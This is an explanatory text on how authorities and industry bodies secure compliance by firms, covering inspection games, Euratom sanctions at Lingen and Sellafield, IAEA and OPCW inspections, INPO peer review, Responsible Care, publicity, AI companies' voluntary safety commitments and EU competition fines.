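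The required inspection rate is higher if inspectors can miss violations, because p is the chance that they visit multiplied by the chance that they notice the violation. If they notice four violations in five, they must visit with a probability of 69 percent for p to reach 56 percent. If they notice only half, even visiting every time isn't enough.

The authority may also act too late to recover the whole gain. If the firm has used up half of it by the time the violation stops, the authority can take away only €5 million, and the required chance of discovery rises from 56 to 77 percent. Some gains can't be recovered. A company that employs too few accountants for five years saves the salaries of those it didn't hire, and an order to hire more doesn't take that money back.

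The authority chooses the chance of inspection, which has so far been treated as fixed. Game theorists model this choice as an inspection game. Suppose an inspection costs the authority 1 unit and catching a violation is worth 5 units to it. If the firm always complied, the authority would stop inspecting to save money. The firm would then start to cheat, and the authority would have to inspect again. In the only stable outcome, both sides act unpredictably. The firm cheats one time in five, which is just often enough to make an inspection worth its cost (5 × 1/5 = 1), and the authority inspects 56 percent of the time.

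Oddly, a fine doesn't reduce cheating in this game. A fine of €2 million lowers the inspection rate at which the firm no longer gains from cheating from 56 to 50 percent, so the authority inspects less. The firm still cheats one time in five, because the cheating rate depends only on what inspections cost the authority and how much it values catching the firm. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in 1989.

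The result holds only if the authority decides afresh each time whether an inspection is worthwhile. If it can commit in advance to inspecting slightly more than 56 percent of the time, and the firm believes it, the firm does best to always comply. An inspection timetable set by law is one way to make that commitment. It protects the inspectors' budget in years when everybody seems to be complying and the visits look like a waste of money.

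### Euratom's four sanctions

Article 83 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) lists four sanctions that the Commission can impose on a firm, from the mildest to the harshest:

1. a warning;
2. the loss of any special benefits, for example funding or technical support;
3. administration of the firm for up to four months by a person or board whom the Commission and the national government choose together;
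4. the withdrawal of some or all of the firm's nuclear material.

The sanctions differ widely in their effect. Withdrawing benefits does nothing to a firm that receives none, but a fuel plant that loses all its uranium has to stop work. The Commission chooses the sanction by the seriousness of the infringement and doesn't have to start with the mildest, so the list is not quite an escalation ladder. Ayres and Braithwaite's responsive regulation, by contrast, starts with persuasion unless there is good reason not to.

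An appeal to the Court of Justice suspends any of these sanctions unless the Court orders immediate enforcement. This exception to the treaty's normal rule favours the firm. In the inspection game, a firm that can delay a corrective measure by going to court keeps more of its gain.

Under Article 82, the Commission can also order a member state, rather than the firm, to end an infringement by a set date, and can take the state to court if it doesn't. The Commission used this power in the case of the pond at Sellafield. Mahony reports that the site's government-owned operator supplied a plan by the deadline of 1 June 2004, but the energy commissioner, Loyola de Palacio, rejected it, saying it lacked a timetable, details and money. She complained that Britain had kept none of the commitments it had made since 2000. That September the Commission decided to take Britain to court.

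### A German fuel plant under administration

In 1990 the Commission imposed the third sanction on Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a company that made reactor fuel at Lingen in north-west Germany. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) describes a series of small mistakes. On 8 May an employee took a box of uranium pellets off a pallet and left the pallet outside, next to the store for empty containers, with three boxes of enriched uranium weighing a total of about 147 kg still on it. Three days later another employee loaded the pallet onto a lorry with 72 empty containers bound for the parent company in the United States. Because of where the containers had stood, he assumed that their radioactive material labels were out of date and replaced them with labels reading "empty".

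The uranium travelled by road to Luxembourg airport, by cargo plane to Seattle and by road to the parent company's plant at Richland, where staff found it in a routine radiation check on 15 May. The seals showed that nobody had removed any material. The German company, which had not noticed that anything was missing, told the Commission the next day.

The company had exported nuclear material without giving advance notice or recording the change in its stock. The general rules required advance notice only for exports above one "effective kilogram", a unit that weights uranium by its enrichment. The three boxes held less than a fifth of that, but the special rules for the Lingen plant covered smaller exports too.

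The Commission accepted that nobody had acted on purpose. The company's annual stock count also differed from its books by only about 0.1 percent. But the Commission considered the infringement too serious for a warning, since the uranium was suitable for further enrichment and the company had no second check that could have caught the error. It put the company under administration, limited to safeguards, for four months. The administrators could see every document, enter every office and give any instruction to managers and staff. Their job was to review the company's internal rules, rewrite them where necessary and supervise their use.

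The German government had to agree to the choice of administrators, and did so in a letter of 15 August, according to the European Commission's (1990) decision appointing them. The administrators started work on 21 August.

The company appealed on 6 October, which suspended the sanction. According to the Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990), the company argued that it had already fixed the problem. The environment ministry of Lower Saxony had visited on 29 May and ordered tighter controls, and the company had complied at once. It had also decided to mark each emptied box and check for radiation whenever it loaded empty containers. In its view, the Commission could simply have sent inspectors. It had received more than 350 shipments of uranium from the American company since 1979 and returned the empty containers each time without another such error.

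These are good arguments, and they raise the question of what the administrators could add. The Commission answered that they would help set up a computerised monitoring system, and that the results would show whether the reforms worked. The Court considered it important that the company had learned of the missing uranium from somebody else. On 7 December, with only two weeks of the four months remaining, it ordered immediate enforcement, noting that the company did not object to the administrators staying until the end. The Court decided the appeal itself in *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), two years after the administration had ended.

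Unlike a warning or a fine, administration lets the authority's own appointees change the faulty procedure without waiting for the firm to act. This suits a fault in the firm's organisation, which outsiders can repair in four months, much better than it would suit a fault that takes years and large investments to repair.

### The Sellafield warning

Sellafield was a far bigger problem than Lingen. British Nuclear Group Sellafield ran the site, which included THORP, a plant that separated plutonium and uranium from spent reactor fuel. The Commission issued the company a formal warning on 15 February 2006 after a series of inspections.

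According to Crosbie, in *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'*, a Commission spokesman said the main findings were that inspectors had been unable to do their work properly, that the company had changed technical features of the plant without telling the Commission, and that its accounts were out of date. As a result, the Commission could not be sure what was happening to the nuclear material at any given time. Romanowicz, in the environmental news site edie, adds that the company had sent some of the required information late.

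The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006* (2006) accused the company of breaking its accounting and reporting duties under the treaty, the safeguards regulation and the rules for the site. It did not find that any nuclear material was missing or had been diverted, and it did not concern safety. The difference between faulty accounts and missing material was easy to overlook at the time. Romanowicz reports that in February 2005 nearly 30 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at Sellafield, enough for several bombs if it was really missing, but that this did not directly prompt the warning. At a plant that handles tonnes of plutonium, a gap of that size may be a measurement error, but good accounts should be able to explain it.

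The company had four months to put the remedies in place and then another six to prove that they worked, with a report to the Commission at the end of each period. If it failed, the Commission could take further legal action.

The deadlines had little effect. They were to run from the publication of the decision, and its summary appeared in the EU's Official Journal only on 19 September 2006. Before then, on 27 April, the company had asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the warning, and the appeal automatically suspended it.

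The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010), the Polish version of its summary of how the case ended, reports that the two sides agreed to put the court case on hold and look for a solution together. Commission officials and company managers met regularly, worked out which improvements the site needed, and agreed on a programme of specific corrections. The company also revised its own, broader plan for improving safeguards at Sellafield. Further meetings followed to check progress. The European Commission's *Summary of Commission activities carried out in 2007* (2008) still described the talks as negotiations.

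Commission officials analysed the company's final report and checked the results on site. They concluded that the company had taken the steps needed to deal with the Commission's complaints, and the Commission repealed the warning on 3 August 2009. The company was still working on its broader plan, and the Commission intended to follow its progress through routine inspections.

The case had taken almost three and a half years, compared with ten months in the original timetable. For most of that time the warning had no legal force, yet the company kept making improvements. It may have done so to avoid losing in court, a harsher sanction or bad publicity, or because it needed to get on with inspectors who were always at the site. The published record doesn't show how much each of these motives mattered.

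The company sued to remove the warning even though the warning carried no fine, which shows that it hurt. The Commission could therefore offer to repeal it in return for verified corrections. This suited both sides, since the Commission wanted reliable accounts and the company wanted a clean record. An authority that treats published warnings as permanent cannot make this offer.

The repairs are more convincing evidence than documents, since officials checked them on site. It is harder to say how much they improved the accounts, because the published summary gives no figures from before and after. The Commission's general assurances are not much help either. In its *Summary of Commission (DG TREN) activities carried out during 2006* (2007), the European Commission said it was satisfied that nobody had diverted nuclear material anywhere in the EU that year. Yet its spokesman said in 2006 that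 it could not be sure what was happening at Sellafield. Seals and cameras can support such a conclusion even where the accounts are weak, but it was presumably less certain for Sellafield than for a plant with good accounts.

### Why the smallest case got the heaviest sanction

The Commission put Lingen under administration for accidentally losing track of three boxes for a week, even though Lingen reported the mistake a day after learning of it. It gave only a warning to the two British sites, Dounreay and Sellafield. Dounreay had kept poor records for most of a year, even after inspectors had pointed out the problem, and Sellafield's failures affected one of the largest stocks of plutonium in the world.

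It treated Dounreay mildly because the plant handled material of uncertain composition, which is hard to measure, and because the operator had already shut the plant down, so there was no immediate danger of a repeat. Lingen was still sending containers to America. This difference in treatment is consistent with a non-punitive approach. If the aim is to prevent the next violation, a firm that has stopped the risky activity needs less pressure than one that carries on, whichever behaved worse.

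The reasoning works less well for Sellafield, which kept operating. The explanation may be partly practical. Administrators could review the procedures of a fuel plant with about 200 employees in four months, but could hardly have done the same at Sellafield. Withdrawing Sellafield's plutonium would have required another place to store it.

Politics may have mattered as well. The Commission can appoint administrators only if the national government agrees. Germany agreed for a private company with an American parent, whereas Britain would have had to let outsiders run a site that the state owned. Three cases are too few to prove that public ownership protected the British operators, but the treaty makes this sanction harder to use against a firm that its government wants to shield.

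### Inspectors who report on states

The IAEA does similar work to Euratom's inspectors on a much larger scale, but its findings are about governments. It reports that in 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. The totals for 2023 were similar, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field that year. That is an average of about eleven days per location, though a uranium enrichment plant gets far more attention than a small laboratory.

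If inspectors find a violation, the IAEA's director general reports it to the 35-state Board of Governors. The board can call on the state to correct the violation. It can also cut off technical assistance and report the case to the UN Security Council. Only the Security Council can order economic sanctions that bind other countries, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

The IAEA can also send a milder signal by withholding its annual conclusion that a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It now does this for states that have very little nuclear material and still use an outdated form of agreement that suspends most inspections, saying that it can no longer draw a conclusion about them. The consequence is small, but it keeps a lack of information from being mistaken for compliance.

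Iran has been through the whole procedure. The board reported it to the Security Council in 2006, and the IAEA (2026) lists six resolutions that the Council adopted by 2010, four of which imposed or extended sanctions. Disputes over access and undeclared material continued. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors took samples at three places that Iran had not declared and found man-made uranium particles at each. The IAEA was still asking for an explanation in 2025. The board found Iran in breach of its obligations again on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month because of the danger.

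In June 2026 the IAEA's director general told the board that inspectors had had no access to the attacked sites for almost a year (IAEA 2026). He said they had just carried out a routine inspection at the Bushehr power plant but had visited no other declared facility during the period under review. The material they could not verify included 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. The agency had lost "continuity of knowledge", which means it can no longer start from its last count and add up the changes. If inspectors return, they will have to find and measure everything again.

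The war explains part of this. The director general said all inspections stopped in February 2026 because of the military conflict. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement to the board published by the British government, several governments blamed Iran for keeping inspectors out and not sending the reports the agency had requested. Either way, the agency didn't get the access that everything else depends on, even though it is linked to a body that can impose sanctions.

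The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) goes further into private industry. It verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, and its inspectors visit ordinary commercial plants that make or use chemicals that could have a role in weapons. Each company sends its declaration to a national authority, which passes it on to the OPCW in The Hague. The OPCW gives the government 48 hours' notice before inspecting a plant that handles the more dangerous industrial chemicals, and five days' notice for most others. Government officials accompany the inspectors.

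Inspectors are mainly looking for chemicals and equipment that don't belong in the plant. Two days' notice helps a firm less in hiding these than in fixing sloppy paperwork, because their traces are harder to remove. Five days' notice gives a guilty firm more of a chance.

In 2019, the last year before the pandemic disrupted its work, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections. Roughly 5,000 plants were liable to inspection, so an average plant had about a 5 percent chance of a visit that year (plants with more dangerous chemicals had a much higher chance). By the formula above, a firm with a 5 percent chance of discovery is deterred only if it stands to lose nineteen times its gain, on top of the gain itself. The OPCW can't impose such a loss on a company, so it relies on national criminal law. The convention obliges every member state to make it a crime to develop or produce chemical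 weapons.

The inspectors' report goes to the government, which has to settle any problem with the company. If the government itself doesn't comply, the member states can restrict its rights in the OPCW, recommend joint measures against it and, in grave cases, bring the matter to the Security Council. In April 2021 they took away Syria's vote after OPCW investigators found that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons.

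The convention also allows any member to demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state at very short notice, and the other state has no right to refuse. On paper this is one of the strongest inspection powers in any treaty, but member states have never used it. A government that demands such an inspection reveals what its intelligence services suspect, invites a demand in return and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

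## Pressure from peers, insurers, publicity and customers

An inspector's findings hurt a company only if they reach someone who has both the power and a reason to act against it. These reactions make up R in the condition g ≤ p(F + R). The authority can often choose who receives the findings, but it has much less influence over whether the recipients care about them.

### How American nuclear operators police one another

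In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident hurt utilities that had nothing to do with it. In the slides *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, Wallace (2011), a former utility executive, counts 100 planned plants that companies cancelled afterwards. Rising costs and weaker demand for electricity also contributed to the cancellations. The owners of the remaining plants saw that one badly run reactor could ruin them all, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within the year. Every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since.

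INPO is a private body that checks the plants against standards it writes with the industry, which are more demanding than federal rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, licenses the plants, checks that they follow the federal rules and can fine or close them. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in 2026. Members' dues pay for most of its budget of about $110 million. About a third of its technical staff are on loan from the plants, and it expected to borrow another 650 people for short visits in 2025. A shift manager from one plant may therefore spend a fortnight watching the shifts at another, and knows where awkward problems usually occur.

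INPO visits each plant about every two years. Full reviews by a team of roughly 18 to 25 people alternate with smaller visits, for which weak plants get larger teams. The reviewers watch operators deal with simulated emergencies, follow maintenance work and look at how managers lead. They then grade the plant from 1 to 5. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) defines 1 as excellent and 5 as a substantially reduced margin to nuclear safety. The utility's chief executive hears the result in person at a closing meeting, so the plant's managers cannot soften it first.

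If a company doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board of directors. INPO can also call the company before INPO's own board, which is made up mostly of the heads of other utilities. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership. It had never done so by 2007, but warned that a suspended company would find it harder to get insurance.

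The utilities insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and have instructed INPO to let the insurer read its evaluation reports. Wallace notes that a plant's rating affects its premium and coverage. An operator that cuts corners may hope that nothing will go wrong and that it will avoid a fine, but it still pays a higher premium every year. Because the utilities own the insurer, each has a financial interest in how well the others run their reactors.

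An insurer has no reason to act on harm that it doesn't cover. The nuclear property insurer covers damage to the plant and the cost of long shutdowns, while separate liability insurance covers injury to the neighbours. The property insurer still has a reason to prevent accidents that would hurt the neighbours, because they will usually wreck the plant too. In an industry where a firm can harm the public without damaging its own equipment, property insurers would have no such reason.

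INPO keeps its reports confidential because, it argues, plant staff would otherwise stop talking frankly. Customers and the public therefore can't see the reports, so nearly all the pressure has to come from peers and the insurer. However, if INPO learns of a breach of federal rules that the company should have reported, it must make sure the NRC hears of it.

Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and it ended up with more authority. American reactors have performed much better since then. In the early 1980s the typical plant ran at 63 percent of its capacity and had six or seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant ran at above 91 percent, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Nobody can say how much of this improvement INPO achieved, because the NRC was tightening its own oversight in the same years and every operator had joined INPO, leaving no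 American plants outside the scheme for comparison.

### Two years of warnings at Peach Bottom

One failure is unusually well documented. INPO's president, Zack Pate, reviewed the recent history of Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in a confidential letter to the company's board. Austin (1988), the company's president, sent the letter to the NRC.

INPO's reviewers found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. They came back a year later, ahead of schedule, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards at the station were "unacceptably low". He found the company's managers defensive, so he wrote again, sent a small team to check on progress and went to Philadelphia for a private meeting. The NRC also tried persuasion. It criticised the plant's management in a report in June 1986, and its chairman met the chief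 executive privately that November. When INPO next evaluated the plant, that autumn, it raised the grade to a 4.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut, after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. Its chairman blamed sloppy management, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). The company's own investigation heard allegations that almost every control room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the preceding months, and that some had played video games.

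After the shutdown, people began to act on INPO's opinion. Pate briefed a committee of the company's board in August 1987 and sent it his letter the following January. According to a chronology by TMIA, a local watchdog group, Austin resigned within weeks, and the chief executive retired in April because of INPO's criticism. The chronology also reports that the NRC proposed to fine the company $1.25 million, while a company spokesman put the cost of the shutdown at $300 million.

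For more than two years, the industry's own experts warned the right person in plain words and with their worst grade, but he did not fix the problem. Peer pressure forced the managers out only after the regulator had closed the plant. INPO's warnings may still work alone in other cases. Because its reports are confidential, the public would not know if a chief executive had taken such a warning seriously and repaired his plant.

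### Nuclear peer review across borders

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which plant operators founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, extended the peer reviews of the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to other countries. INPO runs one of WANO's four regional centres. WANO has been moving towards reviewing each plant every four years, with a follow-up after two. Its review teams come from other companies and mostly from other countries, so a state-owned operator gets an outside opinion that its government might not have requested.

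WANO is the closest thing the nuclear industry has to supranational safety oversight, but it lacks much of what makes American executives listen to INPO. No single regulator backs it in every country, so if its reviewers find a dangerous plant, the response depends on the country, and the national regulator may be weak or close to the operator. No single insurer covers all its members either. Even in the regional centre that INPO runs, operators outside the United States follow INPO's escalation policy voluntarily, according to the NRC report. And since WANO doesn't publish its reviews, an operator that ignores one need not fear bad publicity.

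The operator of Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down in 2011, was a member of WANO. Japan's parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the company, the government and the regulator. Foreign colleagues who visited occasionally were poorly placed to make up for that collusion. WANO responded by making its reviews more frequent, which raises p but barely changes R.

Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO, doubts in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* that other industries can copy it. American utilities, Ellis points out, were mostly regional companies that competed little, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect. They had also all been through the same crisis. Chemical companies had been through a shared crisis too, but they lacked the other conditions.

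### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies, and between 1980 and 1990 the share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body in the United States, made a code called Responsible Care a condition of membership.

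The code called for over 100 management practices, in areas from pollution to emergency planning, but set no targets for results. For instance, a company had to work towards "ongoing reduction" of its waste but decided for itself how much. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent in the result with the chief executive's signature, and nobody from outside had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but in the first decade it expelled no one for this, and competition law limited its use of other penalties. It relied on what one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", holding meetings where the leading firms could embarrass the laggards.

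In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether informal pressure was enough to improve the environmental performance of firms in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register in which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals, and followed 3,606 facilities of about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms belonged to the programme. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then estimated each facility's expected emissions from its product and number of employees, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

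They found that firms in the programme were bigger and better known than non-members. Members also polluted more than similar non-members at the outset and tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. This is consistent with the suspicion that some firms joined to deflect criticism, but they may also have wanted to learn from cleaner firms.

After 1990 the members improved more slowly than other firms. The gap was 0.045 points a year, or about 6 percent of the standard deviation between firms (0.80). When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, before and after joining or leaving, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but few firms joined or left in those years, so that test was based on little data. They cautiously conclude that there is no sign of a benefit and only weak evidence of harm.

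Across the industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After the programme began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. One possible explanation, according to King and Lenox, is that campaigners and regulators turned their attention to non-members. If so, membership lowered R for the companies that most needed the pressure.

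All such comparisons can mislead because firms choose whether to join. If companies joined because they found pollution hard to reduce, they would have improved slowly anyway, and the programme would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this problem with data on 2,735 plants of 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. They used the fact that a company joins as a whole but pollutes plant by plant. Suppose local pressure in New Jersey forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Joining then costs Dow less, because it has to do part of the work anyway, so its plant in Louisiana also becomes more likely to be in the programme. But the pressure gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana. If plants that enter the programme for such outside reasons become cleaner, the programme is probably the cause.

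On average, members' plants reduced their pollution no more than comparable plants of other firms. In several versions of the analysis, their toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7 to 9 percent higher, which would cancel more than a year of the industry's normal progress. The method assumes that a cleaner process at one plant doesn't make it cheaper to clean up the next, although companies do share know-how between their plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested this assumption statistically. Even if it is somewhat wrong, two studies with different methods have not found the reduction that the code was supposed to produce.

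The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimates that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident at a member's plant by about 69 percent. That is a surprisingly large effect, and it comes from a single study, but the contrast makes sense. An explosion can kill a company's own workers, destroy its equipment and put its name in the news, so the company already wants to prevent one and can use whatever its peers teach it. Steady emissions within the legal limits cost the company almost nothing, and the neighbours who breathe them may never learn the source.

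From 2002 the association moved to certification by outside auditors. Both pollution studies end too early to test the change. Its value probably depends on who hires the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. The auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and the factories polluted less. However, these auditors reported to a state regulator that could close a factory, which a trade association cannot do.

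### What publicity does

When an authority publishes its findings, they reach people whom no trade association would tell. The best evidence that this changes behaviour comes from American workplace safety. In 2009 the federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, began to issue press releases about employers with serious violations, generally when the proposed fines reached a cut-off, which was $40,000 in most of the country. A factory with fines of $41,000 is probably much like one with fines of $39,000, but only the first got a press release, so comparing what happened around the two isolates the effect of publicity.

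*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) reports that after a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson calculates that the agency would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Local newspapers and the trade press carried the news, and the evidence suggests that employers most feared the reaction of their own workers, who can ask for higher pay to do a dangerous job, call in a union or leave.

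These numbers are impressive for a measure that costs almost nothing, but they don't show that publicity can replace fines. The neighbouring employers had just read about a fine of at least $40,000 in their own town, from an agency that could visit them next. Publicity from a body that can only publish wouldn't carry the threat of a fine.

In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), Armour, Mayer and Polo studied companies that the British financial regulator or the London Stock Exchange had penalised. The authorities kept their investigations secret until they announced the penalty, so the change in share price that day reflects how investors reacted to the news. On average, the companies lost nearly nine times as much in market value as they had to pay. But share prices fell only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors. When it had harmed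 third parties, prices if anything rose slightly.

This difference greatly changes the compliance condition. With a fine of €1 million and an even chance of discovery, if the victims are customers, R is about €9 million and the expected loss of about €5 million deters any violation worth less than that. If the victims are strangers, R is close to zero, so the limit drops to about €500,000, and without the fine it would be close to zero.

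Customers punish a firm mainly to protect themselves. A saver who learns that a bank mis-sold pensions sees that it may mistreat her too, so she moves her money, and investors expect lower profits. Someone who buys paint learns nothing about the paint from the news that its maker poisoned a river. The people along the river have reason to be angry, but they have no business with the firm to withdraw. American data support this. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters lost about as much market value as their legal penalties cost them, so damage to reputation explains little of the loss.

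Johnson's result fits the same pattern, since a firm has to deal with its workers. An authority can therefore expect publicity to work best when the firm depends on the people at risk.

### Baby milk and the consumer boycott

Campaigners can sometimes get round this problem by finding customers who will act on behalf of strangers. In the 1970s, doctors and aid workers accused Nestlé and other companies of promoting infant formula to mothers in poor countries who had no clean water to mix it with and could not afford enough of it. Americans began boycotting Nestlé in 1977. Hardly any of the boycotters were buying formula in poor countries, but they stopped buying Nestlé's coffee and chocolate.

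In 1981 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes by 118 votes to 1, with the United States voting against. The code prohibits advertising formula to the public, giving free samples to mothers and promoting formula in hospitals. It is a recommendation and binds a company only where a state has put it into law. Through the code, the member states also ask manufacturers to comply whatever their governments do, and invite campaigners to report violations to the companies and the authorities. A network of campaign groups has since monitored the companies and published its findings.

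The boycott had some success. Nestlé set up an audit commission under a former US senator, Edmund Muskie, and in 1984 it agreed to carry out the code, so the organisers called off the boycott. They resumed it in 1988, accusing the company of still supplying hospitals with free formula. Boycotts are hard to use in a limited way, because they take years to build up and organisers can't easily restart them over each new violation. They also work best against companies with famous supermarket products, since people who don't buy formula can't boycott a manufacturer that sells nothing else.

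Compliance is still poor after four decades. WHO and UNICEF surveyed 8,500 parents and pregnant women in eight countries for *How the Marketing of Formula Milk Influences Our Decisions on Infant Feeding* (2022). Just over half had seen or received marketing from formula companies, and in China 97 percent had. Part of the problem is that some of this marketing was legal where it took place. According to the WHO's status report for 2024, 146 of 194 countries have put at least some of the code into law, but only 33 have laws that match it closely. The Access to Nutrition Initiative, a foundation that rates food companies, scored nine large manufacturers against the code in 2021. None complied fully, though Danone scored highest at 68 percent, followed by Nestlé at 57 percent.

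Nestlé may rank near the top partly because of the boycott, since no other company in the industry has faced so much hostile attention. Even so, it scored only 57 percent after one of the longest consumer campaigns in history. The code is also demanding, because companies that comply must give up the marketing that wins them customers.

### Promises by AI companies

Voluntary commitments in artificial intelligence have a much shorter record. In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the White House, including promises to have outsiders test their models before release and to protect the model weights, the files that hold a trained model. Nine more companies signed up over the following year, but no agency was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their promises.

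In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues used public sources to score sixteen companies on their commitments. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 percent. For the security of model weights, the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means that the company had disclosed nothing that would count. It may still have had excellent security and good reasons not to describe it. But outsiders cannot react to a promise they cannot check, so R is zero whether or not the company keeps it.

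At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, and later four more, promised to publish safety frameworks setting out the level at which they would consider risks intolerable and how they would stay below it. Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025, when Stelling and colleagues scored them in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52 percent.

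The criteria go well beyond what the companies promised in Seoul, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. Most companies published a document, which anyone can check, but almost none said at what point they would stop developing a model, which is the commitment that could hurt them most.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had gone further than most by pledging in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. A new version of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

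Anthropic publicly revised its pledge to pause, as the author of a voluntary promise always can. The decision is defensible, since a pause by one company does little for safety if its rivals carry on, and an honest revision is better than a pledge that nobody intends to keep. But the pledge now lapses when competitors are close behind, which is when keeping it would be hardest. The prospect of bad publicity was not enough to prevent the change, because the people whom a pause would protect are mostly strangers to the company, and its customers were likely to prefer a better model sooner.

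The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. NDTV Profit lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

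The accord is too new to have a record. On paper it improves on the promises of 2023, because an auditor can see things that a company doesn't publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the reports may come to resemble those from Gujarat before the experiment. If the reports go only to the company's board, they may have as little effect as INPO's first warnings about Peach Bottom. The six companies would have something to lose if an auditor's findings reached an insurer, or a regulator able to stop a model's release.

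## Fines and periodic penalties imposed on firms

A fine works even if customers, insurers and rivals don't care about a violation. The authority sets the fine F in the condition g ≤ p(F + R), and it can set F high when R is close to zero. Few supranational bodies can fine companies. The European Commission has the longest record of doing so, first in coal and steel and later in competition law. Since 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has been able to fine large banks, and the EU's securities regulator can fine credit rating agencies.

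### From inspection to payment

An authority needs explicit legal power to impose a financial penalty on a firm, and the law normally sets a maximum. The 1951 treaty founding the European Coal and Steel Community gave this power to the Community's executive, and the European Commission inherited it in 1967. A steel company that exceeded a binding production quota could be fined up to the full value of the extra steel.

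The authority must then put its case to the firm and hear its reply. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 18 July 1990* (1990), on a cartel of stainless steel producers, gives the dates of each step. Officials inspected the offices of seven companies in April 1988. In October the Commission invited the companies' comments in a letter of the kind competition lawyers now call a statement of objections. The companies answered in writing by January 1989, added to their answers by March, and sent representatives to a three-day hearing in May. The Commission adopted its decision in July 1990, 27 months after the inspection. In competition cases today, firms can also read the Commission's file before they reply.

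The Commission published its current method for calculating competition fines in 2006. It takes up to 30 percent of the firm's yearly sales of the product concerned and multiplies the result by the number of years the violation lasted. For a cartel, it adds 15 to 25 percent of one year's sales, so that even a short violation is expensive. It then adjusts the total for circumstances such as earlier offences. Suppose a cartel member sold €200 million of the product a year for three years, and the Commission uses 20 percent for both steps. The basic amount is €120 million plus €40 million, and an increase of half for an earlier offence brings it to €240 million. But the law caps the fine at 10 percent of the firm's worldwide turnover, so if that turnover is €1.5 billion, the firm pays €150 million.

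The firm can appeal to the EU's courts, which can annul the decision if the Commission got the law or the facts wrong. The courts can also lower or raise the fine.

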